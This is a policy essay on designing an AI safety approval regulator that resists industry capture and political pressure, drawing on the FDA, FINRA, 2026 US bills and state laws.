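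More reassuringly, *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan and colleagues, 2015) found that SEC lawyers who later joined private law firms had on average been tougher enforcers, perhaps because toughness showed employers their skill. But an AI approver seems closer to the patent office, because a developer would value a former reviewer who knew how to get a protocol approved, and reviewers would know this while they were still reviewing.

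Long bans on working for developers would reduce this temptation but would also put off many of the people the body needs. A narrower rule might bring most of the benefit. New staff would not handle their former employer's files for a couple of years, and nobody who had assessed a company's protocol could join that company for a similar period. People who trained together and admire the same research also tend to find the same arguments reasonable, and this rule wouldn't change that. To counter this subtler influence, the body would need some staff from outside the field, such as accident investigators.

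### When distance from politicians helps the industry

Independence from politicians can make regulatory capture worse. A president hears from many industries and from voters who might suffer if a model helped someone attack a hospital, whereas a small commission hears mostly from applicants. If ministers lose interest in the commission, it still needs political support when its budget or powers are debated, and the companies it regulates are the obvious source. Huntington blamed the Interstate Commerce Commission's troubles on this kind of reliance.

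Legal protection also keeps commissioners in office when they favor the companies they regulate. Suppose a commission has grown close to developers over several years, and voters then elect a president who promised to be stricter. With for-cause protection, the lenient commissioners would stay until their terms ended. *Slaughter* has removed this problem for most US commissions, but it remains in countries whose law allows strong protection.

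Political control does not keep industry out. A company that fails to persuade the technical staff can try the president instead, and Amazon's chief executive took his company's finding about Fable 5 to the Treasury secretary. The practical task is to make it harder for companies to influence either the technical staff or the political officials above them.

Rachel Barkow, a law professor at New York University, argued in *Insulating Agencies* (2010) that American lawyers had thought too much about removal clauses and too little about why Congress insulates agencies, which is often to stop well-organized interests from dominating them. Her remedies include funding that the industry's allies in Congress cannot easily cut, and limits on where officials work before and after their time at the agency. She also saw value in letting state officials enforce the same law, and in agencies publishing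 information that wins them public support. She warned that if Congress gave another agency with a different mission a say in an agency's decisions, the other agency could undo its work.

None of these remedies depends on a removal clause, so nearly all of them survive *Slaughter*. Publication seems the most valuable for AI. If a body regularly reported how many protocols it had refused, and how often approved models later caused trouble, journalists and legislators could use those figures to defend it when a developer complained. State enforcement would also help, because a company would have to win over several officials who answer to different voters.

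Barkow's advice on money is harder to put into practice. The obvious way to free an AI body from annual appropriations is to charge developers fees, which gives the industry another means of influencing that body. American drug regulation has relied on such fees for more than thirty years.

### Fees and deadlines in drug review

In the early 1990s, the FDA was slow and short of reviewers. In 1992 Congress let it charge drug companies for reviewing their products, and the agency promised in return to meet deadlines. It now aims to decide 90 per cent of standard applications for new drugs within ten months and priority ones within six. For most new drugs, that time is counted from the end of a 60-day filing period. The fee for an application with clinical data is more than $4 million, and fees pay for roughly two-thirds of the drug review programme.

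The fee itself gives the FDA little incentive to approve a particular drug, because the company owes it whether the FDA approves the drug or refuses it. The renewal process is more worrying, because Congress has to reauthorize the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its performance goals with the industry. The agency also consults patients' groups, but the companies still help decide how fast it reviews their drugs.

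Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn studied the effects of the FDA's drug-review deadlines in "Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems" (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2008). They examined new drug approvals from 1950 to 2005 and found that once the deadlines existed, approvals bunched in the weeks just before them. Then, among drugs submitted since January 1993, they compared those approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at other times.

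| Later problem | Odds ratio for approvals just before a deadline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning, the FDA's most serious kind | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer drops at least one dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

If safety problems forced 2 in 100 of the other drugs off the market (an invented figure), an odds ratio of 5.5 would imply about 10 in 100 for drugs approved just before a deadline. The confidence interval would run from just under 3 in 100 to about 36 in 100. Withdrawals are rare, so a few drugs have a large effect on the result.

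Three FDA officials, Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple, replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that they could not reproduce the findings from the agency's own records. Carpenter's team corrected its data and defended the main conclusion. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems after approvals made just before a deadline. They also found signs that deadlines interfered with the late discussions in which an agency settles its doubts.

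Doubtful drugs take longer to review and so reach the deadline more often, which probably explains part of the pattern. But the comparison group included drugs that the FDA approved after missing a deadline, and those were presumably at least as doubtful. The exact ratios deserve little weight after this exchange, but hard deadlines still seem more likely than not to have made some approvals worse.

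Faster review also did a lot of good. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that quicker access to drugs under the fee law saved well over 100,000 life-years, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons led to the loss of at most about 56,000. *Era of Faster FDA Drug Approval* (Frank and colleagues, 2014) found that 26.7% of drugs approved after the law later received a new black-box warning or left the market, compared with 21.2% of those approved before it. Both papers could be right, since faster review can let through more drugs with serious safety problems and still save lives overall. Nobody has comparable estimates for AI releases.

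A body that approves AI safety protocols would need a deadline for its decisions, because without one a hostile official could block a release by doing nothing. But the body should be able to extend the deadline if it publishes its reason. The legislature should set the fees and the timetable, so that the body never has to bargain over its income with the developers it is judging.

### How FINRA works

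The proposal that came closest to adoption in Washington in 2026 would have gone further than fees. It used FINRA, the private regulator of stockbrokers, as its model.

FINRA receives no taxpayer money. Brokerage firms fund it through fees based on their revenue, their trading and the number of brokers they employ, and it spends more than $1 billion a year. Governors from outside the industry must outnumber industry governors on its board, and firms elect seven of the industry governors. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, even a public majority may be subject to "composition drift", in which the outside members gradually acquire interests of their own.

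Critics think FINRA is too gentle with the firms that fund it. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring brokerages over investors. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that some large firms find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than obeying the rules. The consultancy SLCG found that FINRA gave no firm its new "restricted" label for high-risk brokers in the first year it could, although SLCG thought at least 13 firms deserved it. SLCG advises firms that work on securities lawsuits, so it has some interest in finding fault, but it used public records that others can check.

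A regulator can fail without being captured, for example because it doubts that it has jurisdiction. In 2009 a committee of FINRA's board examined why staff at FINRA and its predecessor had missed a fraud of about $7 billion by the financier Allen Stanford. The staff had received credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005, but doubted whether their rules covered the products he sold. An AI approval body could easily make the same mistake with a model that fell just short of its definition of "frontier".

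FINRA publishes brokers' disciplinary records, so outsiders can judge its work. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) used these records in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* and found that about 7 per cent of financial advisers had a record of misconduct and that roughly a third of those were repeat offenders.

An AI regulator funded like FINRA might be more vulnerable to pressure from a single company than FINRA is. FINRA collects fees from more than three thousand firms, and a firm that sells securities to the public generally has to belong. An AI version might depend on five or six developers for most of its income. If membership were voluntary, one angry company could leave and take a fifth of the budget with it. A Council on Foreign Relations proposal would partly address this by using industry money only for shared testing equipment and money from neutral sources for deciding what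 counts as safe. The split is meant to avoid the conflict of interest at credit-rating agencies, which earned their fees from the issuers whose bonds they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

### The plan of July 2026

On 14 July 2026, Hassabis proposed a standards body modeled on FINRA in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need expensive researchers and a lot of computing power. Developers would help write the tests at first. Later the body would build "held-out" tests, kept secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger seemed serious enough.

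Hassabis wrote that the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, but he did not say how many. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026), he went further and described a board with a majority of independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Distinguished scientists would be hard to bully, and many would have reputations to lose. But a good number also hold shares in AI companies, advise them or have students who work there. A rule on financial interests would therefore do more to protect the board's independence than appointing prizewinners.

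Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering something similar. According to Eastland and Cook, who relied on unnamed sources, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC, as FINRA does. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it, and one source said Trump had not yet seen it. The plan would have given Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger role in setting safety standards. This might have been its best feature, because banks fear AI-assisted cyberattacks and could have argued against lenient tests with as much money and expertise as the developers.

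The SEC's role was odd, however, because the agency has no particular knowledge of AI models. Kahn notes that it is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory bodies and oversee them. But that authority concerns the securities business, and OpenAI and Anthropic were not publicly traded, so Congress would probably have had to extend it before the body could bind a developer. The president can also now dismiss SEC commissioners at will, which would have given him control over the SEC while the industry funded the self-regulatory body beneath it.

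The Hassabis plan won praise from people who seldom agree. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman endorsed it. Sam Altman called it "thoughtful", and Elon Musk said it was "a good starting point for discussions". David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser who had opposed anything like licensing, thought it better than direct government regulation. The plan may deserve this praise, but companies would also praise a plan if they expected it to create a regulator they could tolerate.

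Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who now runs a nonprofit for AI safety research, accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests, but he wanted independent audits of whether companies had met the standards and a precise timetable for making the tests mandatory. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, that could block a model from its first day, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).

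### Over the officials' heads

By August, officials were circulating a draft executive order to create the self-regulatory body, but it then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a September Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of why. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Musk each spoke to Trump about the plan. They worried about who would run the body and whether it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump did not approve the plan. The account comes from unnamed people familiar with the conversations. If it is right, Musk had turned against an idea he had welcomed weeks earlier.

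In May, Trump had similarly called off the signing of an order on voluntary model reviews shortly before the ceremony, after conversations with Zuckerberg, Musk and Sacks, according to *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal* (Görgen, 2026). The decision reportedly surprised Bessent and Wiles, whose colleagues had spent months on the text. Officials have since told AI executives that it is hard to build agreement when chief executives call the president directly.

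The objection about concentrated power was fair, and chief executives may lobby a president about future policy like anyone else. No regulator existed yet, so these conversations were not capture. But they show how a company would probably respond to an approving body's unwelcome decision. If the company could reach one person above the body, it would not have to persuade the body's board or scientists.

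American law already bars officials in formal hearings from taking private advice on a case from interested outsiders, and requires them to put any such contact on the record. In 1993 a federal appeals court applied the rule to the president's staff, in a dispute over logging and the spotted owl (*Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee*). Congress could require the same for AI approvals. It is uncertain whether the present Supreme Court would let such a rule bind the White House, but Congress could at least require the approving body to disclose every contact it receives.

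After the order stalled, the three developers whose power had worried Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk continued without the government. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported nine days later that they hoped to launch it by early 2027. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set standards for pre-release testing and incident reporting, and certify auditors. Stan (2026) points out in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the reports did not describe any means of enforcement.

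The companies approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House AI adviser, to lead the body, and also considered Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden (ETV Bharat, *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027*, 2026). Either could give the body good contacts in government. But unlike FINRA, it would have no public agency that can overrule it and no compulsory membership, so a developer that disliked a finding could leave.

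Some commentators would still choose a private body over a public one. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. Worrying about White House control is reasonable after *Slaughter*, but a private body would depend on the developers instead unless someone else paid for it.

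### Lobbying and election money

AI companies' spending on federal lobbying has grown quickly but is still small for companies of their size. The table combines disclosures reported in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* and Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Nvidia's first-half figure is its total for the year to September minus its third-quarter spending.

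| Company | January to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | – | $5.9 million |
| Google | about $6.5 million | – |
| Microsoft | about $5 million | – |
| Nvidia | $3.89 million | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | $1.53 million |

Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* puts the combined third-quarter lobbying spending of Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI at about $7.5 million, 61 per cent more than a year earlier. The companies' own figures add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the gap to different accounting methods, which also make the companies hard to compare exactly.

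OpenAI lobbied the White House, Congress and the Commerce Department, among others, about cybersecurity evaluations of its most advanced models and about frameworks for safety oversight. The US institute that tests OpenAI's products is part of the Commerce Department, so the company was lobbying its tester's parent department. This is legal and not necessarily harmful, since OpenAI knows things about those tests that officials need to hear. An approving body could get the same information through public comments.

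Election spending is much larger. Leading the Future, a political action committee that opposes strict AI rules, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. The industry is spending on both sides. This makes it less likely that money will simply buy leniency, but it gives each developer allies in office who may want to help it or hurt its rivals.

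Officials at an executive agency would know who the president's donors were when they reviewed a donor's protocol. The Wall Street Journal reports that Brockman and his wife have given $25 million to Trump and affiliated organizations, that Altman has attended fundraisers with Trump, and that Huang has contributed to the new White House ballroom. This doesn't prove that any donor received anything in return.

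An industry can outspend its critics and still lose if enough people care about the subject. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. People are less likely to care this much about an obscure approval than about an election.

### Nvidia's chips and the Commerce Department

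Most current bills would put an AI regulator in the Commerce Department, which already decides whether to license sensitive exports. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200, an advanced AI chip, to approved Chinese customers.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing data that a Republican committee chairman released that month. By 11 May, the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. None had shipped by that date, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China.

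The New York Times reported that some approved buyers had ties to blacklisted companies or to suppliers of China's military. It also reported that Commerce agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and major Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. Nvidia's lawyers then contacted the agents, and the case went to the Justice Department in late 2025. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The lawyers may not have caused the transfer by contacting the agents, since the Justice Department is a normal destination for a smuggling case.

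The claim about Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is weaker still. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia holdings associated with his family influenced his decisions, but the existence of an investigation does not establish that they did. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist on 23 November, after the affair became public.

Reasonable officials could also have supported the sales without any lobbying, because Chinese developers who depend on American chips may be slower to build their own, and the revenue pays for Nvidia's research. But the government had announced that it would take 25 per cent of the revenue, so it stood to gain from each approval. An AI body that charged a percentage of a model's sales would have the same conflict of interest, which a flat fee would avoid.

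Trump later did Huang a favour as well. Huang resigned in November 2026 over a personal scandal, and Nvidia's board, which had said it did not intend to bring him back, reinstated him 11 days later after Trump and Vance pressed the directors. Five Democratic senators demanded to know why the president had intervened. A licensing officer at the Commerce Department who had doubts about Nvidia's next application would already know that the president favoured the company.

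The public learned the scale of the chip approvals about six months after the department had made them, and only because a committee chairman chose to release the records. Export licensing is confidential by default, mainly to protect companies' commercial secrets. If an AI approving body joined the same department and also kept its decisions confidential, outsiders might not learn of a bad approval until long after the developer had released the model. The statute would have to make publication the default for AI decisions, whatever the rest of the department does.

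## How would the designs now proposed stand up to pressure?

Nearly every major AI safety bill before Congress in December 2026 would give officials whom the president can dismiss the power to block a model. After *Slaughter*, Congress has little choice about that. The bills differ more in what those officials must publish, who else can act, and what happens if nobody decides in time. These differences could determine whether a president can get a particular result.

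### The bills in Congress

Hashim and colleagues compare the three bills that would go furthest: a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act; and Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models.

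The MONITOR Act would create a body whose approval developers would need before releasing an advanced model. Licensed private auditors, known as independent verification organizations, would evaluate the models. Hashim and colleagues think the act would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Even that would be some improvement, because the statute would be public, while the White House has kept its testing framework secret.

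The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before release, and before the companies' own staff use them. Models would have to meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The US institute could also limit how fast a developer's models improve. Such limits might be good safety policy, but they would let officials slow one company while its rivals caught up, so every developer would have a strong reason to lobby over them.

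The act's timetable is a weakness because the secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, while most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. In the meantime, the secretary could halt a model without the standards and evaluators that are supposed to inform the decision. Howard Lutnick was in roughly that position when he restricted Anthropic's models in June. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors' press release, promises due process and describes an emergency power for "a serious and immediate danger". How much this would restrain a secretary depends on who has to be convinced of the danger.

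The FRONTIER Act is the closest of the three to enforced self-regulation, except that private bodies would judge the companies' rules. Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original version in July. A new under secretary of commerce would license verification organizations, which would assess whether a very large developer's safety protocol would adequately reduce catastrophic risk if followed properly. A separate auditor would certify that the developer was following it. Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, praises this design for keeping detailed technical standards, which soon become outdated, out of the statute.

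The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development only if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article about the bill's June predecessor, argues that the government should license private verifiers because the necessary tests do not exist yet. This is a fair reason to use outside expertise, but until the tests are settled, the licensing criteria will also depend on judgement, and an administration could change who judges the protocols by changing who qualifies for a licence.

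A post on the forum LessWrong, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, criticizes the July version for saying too little about the office. This gives the commerce secretary more control, because the secretary can decide whatever the statute leaves out, such as the size of the office's staff.

The July bill did include one check outside the president's control. *Congress moves at tech pace*, also on LessWrong, notes that the Government Accountability Office would report each year on whether the auditors remained independent of the companies. The president cannot dismiss the head of that office, so the reports could continue even if the Commerce Department lost interest in their independence.

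Two other bills would involve different departments. The American AI Security Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, would require developers to show new models to the National Security Agency (NSA) before deployment. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review, MeriTalk reports. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026). Each bill has a sensible purpose, but if Congress passed several of them, a president who failed to persuade one department to stop a company could try another.

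Anthropic's draft bill, which it has shared privately with members of Congress, would close off that route. Only the Commerce Department could act against a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt it, as Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains. The department would need to show that the model could foreseeably and soon cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

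Anthropic had to shut down two models after a hurried order, so it has an obvious interest in such a rule. Its position may have changed since. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for legislation that would, among other things, let the government block models deemed unsafe, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026).

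Any of these bills would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress, so an override would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* describes Trump as bristling at anything that could hinder the industry. He might still sign a bill that gave his commerce secretary new powers, but he would have less reason to accept a duty to publish findings that embarrassed the secretary.

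### What the states could add

The state laws described in Tam's *United States* require companies to disclose information or undergo audits, but do not require a state official to approve a safety protocol. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish their protocols and report critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. The Illinois audits concern compliance, so they could catch a company that ignored its own protocol but might pass one that followed a weak protocol.

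California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI developers. A certified developer would gain a defence in lawsuits over harm from its models. Voters elect the attorney general, so neither the president nor the governor could dismiss the official who supervised the certifiers. However, certification would be voluntary, so a developer that failed to get a certificate could still release its model. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would set up a public register of AI auditors and let people report misconduct by them.

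The states' contribution depends on how much authority Congress leaves them. The July FRONTIER Act would have barred them from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's revision would preserve stronger state laws, while Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on the same subjects. Uniform rules would spare companies duplicate audits. But if Congress removed the state audits and the White House then weakened the federal ones, nobody outside the federal government could compel an audit.

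### Who would decide

The table compares the main proposals. Details of the FRONTIER Act come from the July version, and the last column assumes ordinary rules on court review apply. A dash marks a point that published accounts leave open.

| Proposal | Who decides | Who can dismiss or instruct them | Who pays | What becomes public | Who reviews the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act draft | Commerce secretary, with government evaluators | President | Congress, presumably | More information from developers | Federal courts |
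| MONITOR Act | Regulator in Commerce, with private verifiers | President | – | – | Federal courts |
| FRONTIER Act | Private verifiers judge protocols; commerce secretary acts in emergencies | Under secretary licenses verifiers; president can dismiss both officials | – | Developers' reports, with redactions | Federal courts |
| American AI Security Act | NSA recommends what a developer must do before deployment | President | Congress, presumably | – | Federal courts, though some evidence would be secret |
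| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | President | Congress, presumably | – | Federal courts |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, if Commerce asks | President can instruct Commerce but cannot dismiss the judge | – | Developers' safety plans and reports on new models | Appeals court |
| Illinois SB 315 | Private auditors check compliance; nobody approves | – | – | – | – |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Private bodies certify developers | Attorney general can withdraw a body's designation | – | – | State courts |

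AB 1405 is missing because it would register auditors without giving anyone a decision to make.

The proposals require more openness from companies than from the officials who judge them. In June 2026, outsiders could read Anthropic's account of the disputed jailbreak but had no government finding to compare it with. Requiring companies to publish more would not have changed that.

### Approval by Friday

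Suppose an approving body's staff find on Wednesday that a developer's protocol would not stop a determined user from getting help with a biological weapon, but the president wants it approved by Friday.

If the body is an office in the Commerce Department, the president can probably get his way. He gives the order to the commerce secretary, who passes it to the official in charge. If that official refuses, the president can dismiss the official and usually install an acting replacement. The public doesn't see the staff's finding unless someone leaks it or the law requires its publication.

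Under the MONITOR Act, at least, someone would have to approve the release. Under the SAFE and FRONTIER acts, the secretary's main power is to block a model, so the president would only need the secretary to do nothing. American courts seldom review inaction. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners sentenced to death asked the FDA to stop states from using certain drugs in lethal injections. The Supreme Court held that courts should generally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. Requiring explicit approval therefore has an advantage over a power to block, because it produces a decision that somebody might challenge.

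Although the president could dismiss an independent commission's members at will, its ability to resist pressure would still depend on its voting rules. Suppose three of five members oppose a protocol and three members make a quorum. If the president dismisses one opponent, the remaining members split 2–2 and the protocol fails. If he dismisses all three, the commission has no quorum. But if he dismisses two, the remaining three can approve the protocol 2–1 within days.

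Congress could prevent this by requiring three votes for an approval, however many members remained. Dismissals alone could then never produce an approval, although the threat of dismissal might still change a member's vote. Such a rule can cause deadlock, as it often does at the Federal Election Commission, which needs four votes from its six seats to pursue an enforcement case.

An industry-funded body under a public agency, like the one the White House considered in July, would be harder for the president to pressure directly. He could not dismiss its directors, so he would need the agency to overrule them. If the law required the agency to give notice, hear objections and issue its own order, it probably could not do so by Friday. He might have more success calling the chief executives of the companies that fund the body. A board that depended on those companies might conclude that its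 staff had been overcautious, and outsiders would struggle to tell this from an honest technical disagreement.

Anthropic's draft would not require approval. The developer could release the model unless a judge stopped it, and a judge could act only if the Commerce Department asked. Outside evaluators would have to warn the department of an imminent risk within 72 hours, but the president could tell the department to ignore the warning. The staff might also find a safeguard inadequate without being able to show a near-term risk of more than 50 casualties, which is the draft's threshold.

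The FRONTIER Act's June predecessor offered a partial remedy. If a private verifier found a product too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could ask a court to block it. Adding this provision would make Anthropic's design hold up much better against a lenient administration, because even if the president told the federal attorney general not to act, the fifty state attorneys general, whom the president can't instruct, could take the evidence to a judge. Some would have political motives of their own, but they would still have to prove their case.

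### Refusing a sound protocol

Now suppose the staff find the protocol sound, and the president wants it refused because he dislikes the company.

Anthropic's draft would protect the company well. Commerce Department lawyers would have to persuade a judge that the model posed a grave near-term risk, while the company could point to the staff's favourable finding. The lawyers would very likely lose. The president could not easily turn to another agency either, because the draft bars all of them from suspending a model. A judge with life tenure can help protect a company that the government wants to harm, but nobody can ask that judge to correct the government's leniency unless the statute gives them the right.

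An office in the Commerce Department could refuse the protocol within a day. The company could challenge the refusal in court, and courts can reject a false explanation. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence suggested he had contrived it. But the ruling came fifteen months after Ross announced the question. A new model kept off the market for that long would lose most of its value, so a right to sue would help only if the court had to hear the case quickly.

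The president could now exploit a commission's three-vote minimum by dismissing three of the five members, which would stop all approvals until the Senate confirmed a replacement. That would also hold up companies he favoured, so he would more likely put quiet pressure on individual members. He would need to change more than one vote if the commission agreed with its staff. If the statute required written reasons, every member who voted against a sound protocol would have to defend that vote.

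The danger at an industry-funded body would come partly from the applicant's rivals, who might welcome a refusal even if nobody in the White House asked for one. Congress could bar executives of other developers from voting on an application or seeing its confidential parts. If the body approved the protocol, the president could still have the supervising agency reverse the decision, but the agency would have to issue an order that the company could challenge in court.

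### Rules for the decision itself

Congress cannot stop a president from dismissing most senior officials, but it can regulate how those officials make decisions. The most useful rule would require technical staff to publish their finding before the head of the body acts on it. The published part could briefly state which dangers the staff examined, whether the safeguards against each were adequate, and how confident the staff were. It could leave out the prompts and methods that would help an attacker.

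The July FRONTIER Act would make much less public. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), developers would publish a report on each new frontier model but could redact it to protect trade secrets, risk-prevention mechanisms, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. PolicyRisk, a site that summarizes bills, reports that the assessments given to the under secretary would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Some of this secrecy is necessary, but the exemptions seem broad enough to hide the assessors' conclusion as well as their methods. An official could then ignore an unfavourable assessment without the public knowing it existed.

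Written reasons are a second safeguard. Since *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), federal courts have judged an agency's decision by the reasons its officials gave when they made it, so lawyers cannot defend it later with new ones. An official ruling on an AI protocol would have to say which tests justified approval or which missing safeguard justified rejection. Citing "national security concerns" would not be enough by itself, although a judge could examine classified evidence in private.

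The official in charge should still be able to overrule the staff, who may be too cautious or may misunderstand a new kind of safeguard. A statute could require an official who does so to sign a public order that identifies the staff's finding and explains why the official rejected it. The order could also list any contact from the White House about the case.

A short wait would make the order more useful. If an approval against staff advice took effect after seven days, a president who got one would still have to wait for the release, and legislators, journalists and state attorneys general could read the finding in the meantime. A wait would matter less for refusals, which officials can reverse later.

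Publicity would not stop a president who was willing to accept the criticism. Someone outside the executive would need the right to go to court. Developers will usually have that right after a refusal, so what is missing is a way to challenge bad approvals. Congress could build on the July FRONTIER Act, under which state attorneys general could opt in to receive incident reports and enforce civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. It could let the same officials challenge an approval that contradicted the staff's finding, and give the court a few weeks to rule. They might still need to show that the approval threatened a concrete injury to their state.

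Court review also has limits on technical questions. A judge can tell whether an official ignored a finding or gave a reason that did not fit the evidence, but usually cannot tell whether a test for biological knowledge was good. If a president filled the technical staff with people who always found protocols adequate, their reports would agree with the final decisions, and a court would have little to object to. The rules for decisions therefore depend on some protection for the staff, including hiring on merit and a right to publish a dissent.

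### When the deadline passes

Under Gottheimer and Lawler's bill, a missed deadline could decide a case. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model, which could be extended by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government didn't finish the review in time.

The deadline protects developers from a slow or hostile agency. It also lets a president get a model released without approval. He could tell the NSA to give the review a low priority or move its testers to other work, and the model could be released once the deadline passed. Nobody would have to sign an order, give a reason or contradict the staff in writing.

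American merger law works similarly. Companies planning a large merger notify the government, usually wait 30 days, and can complete the deal if the agencies do not intervene. An agency that wants to stop the merger normally has to ask a court to block it. The system has operated since the 1970s, so a default in favour of the applicant can work. However, a government can sometimes break up a company after a harmful merger, but it has no comparable remedy once people around the world have copied a dangerous model.

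The opposite default, under which a missed deadline means refusal, would let officials block a disfavoured company's product by ignoring its protocol, without having to find anything wrong with it. The default could instead follow the staff's finding. If the staff had found the protocol sound, it would take effect when the deadline passed, and if they had found it inadequate, the developer would have to revise it. The head of the body could overrule the staff before the deadline, but only by issuing a public order.

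Such a rule would remove the advantage of doing nothing. It would probably also satisfy the Supreme Court's requirement that a senior official be able to review the decisions of junior ones, because the head would have had the chance to do so. The remaining risk is that a president would stop the staff from finishing. The developer or a state attorney general could then ask a judge to set a deadline and order the government to provide the necessary staff and computers. This remedy would be clumsy, but the people responsible would have to explain the delay in court.

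### Would a second approval help?

Congress could also require two bodies to approve each protocol, so that a president would have to pressure both. This could block more sound protocols as well as more unsafe ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that each body wrongly approves 30% of unsafe protocols and wrongly refuses 30% of sound ones, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Both would approve an unsafe protocol in 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of cases. They would both approve a sound one in only 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of cases, so the share of sound protocols refused would rise from 30% with one body to 51% with two.

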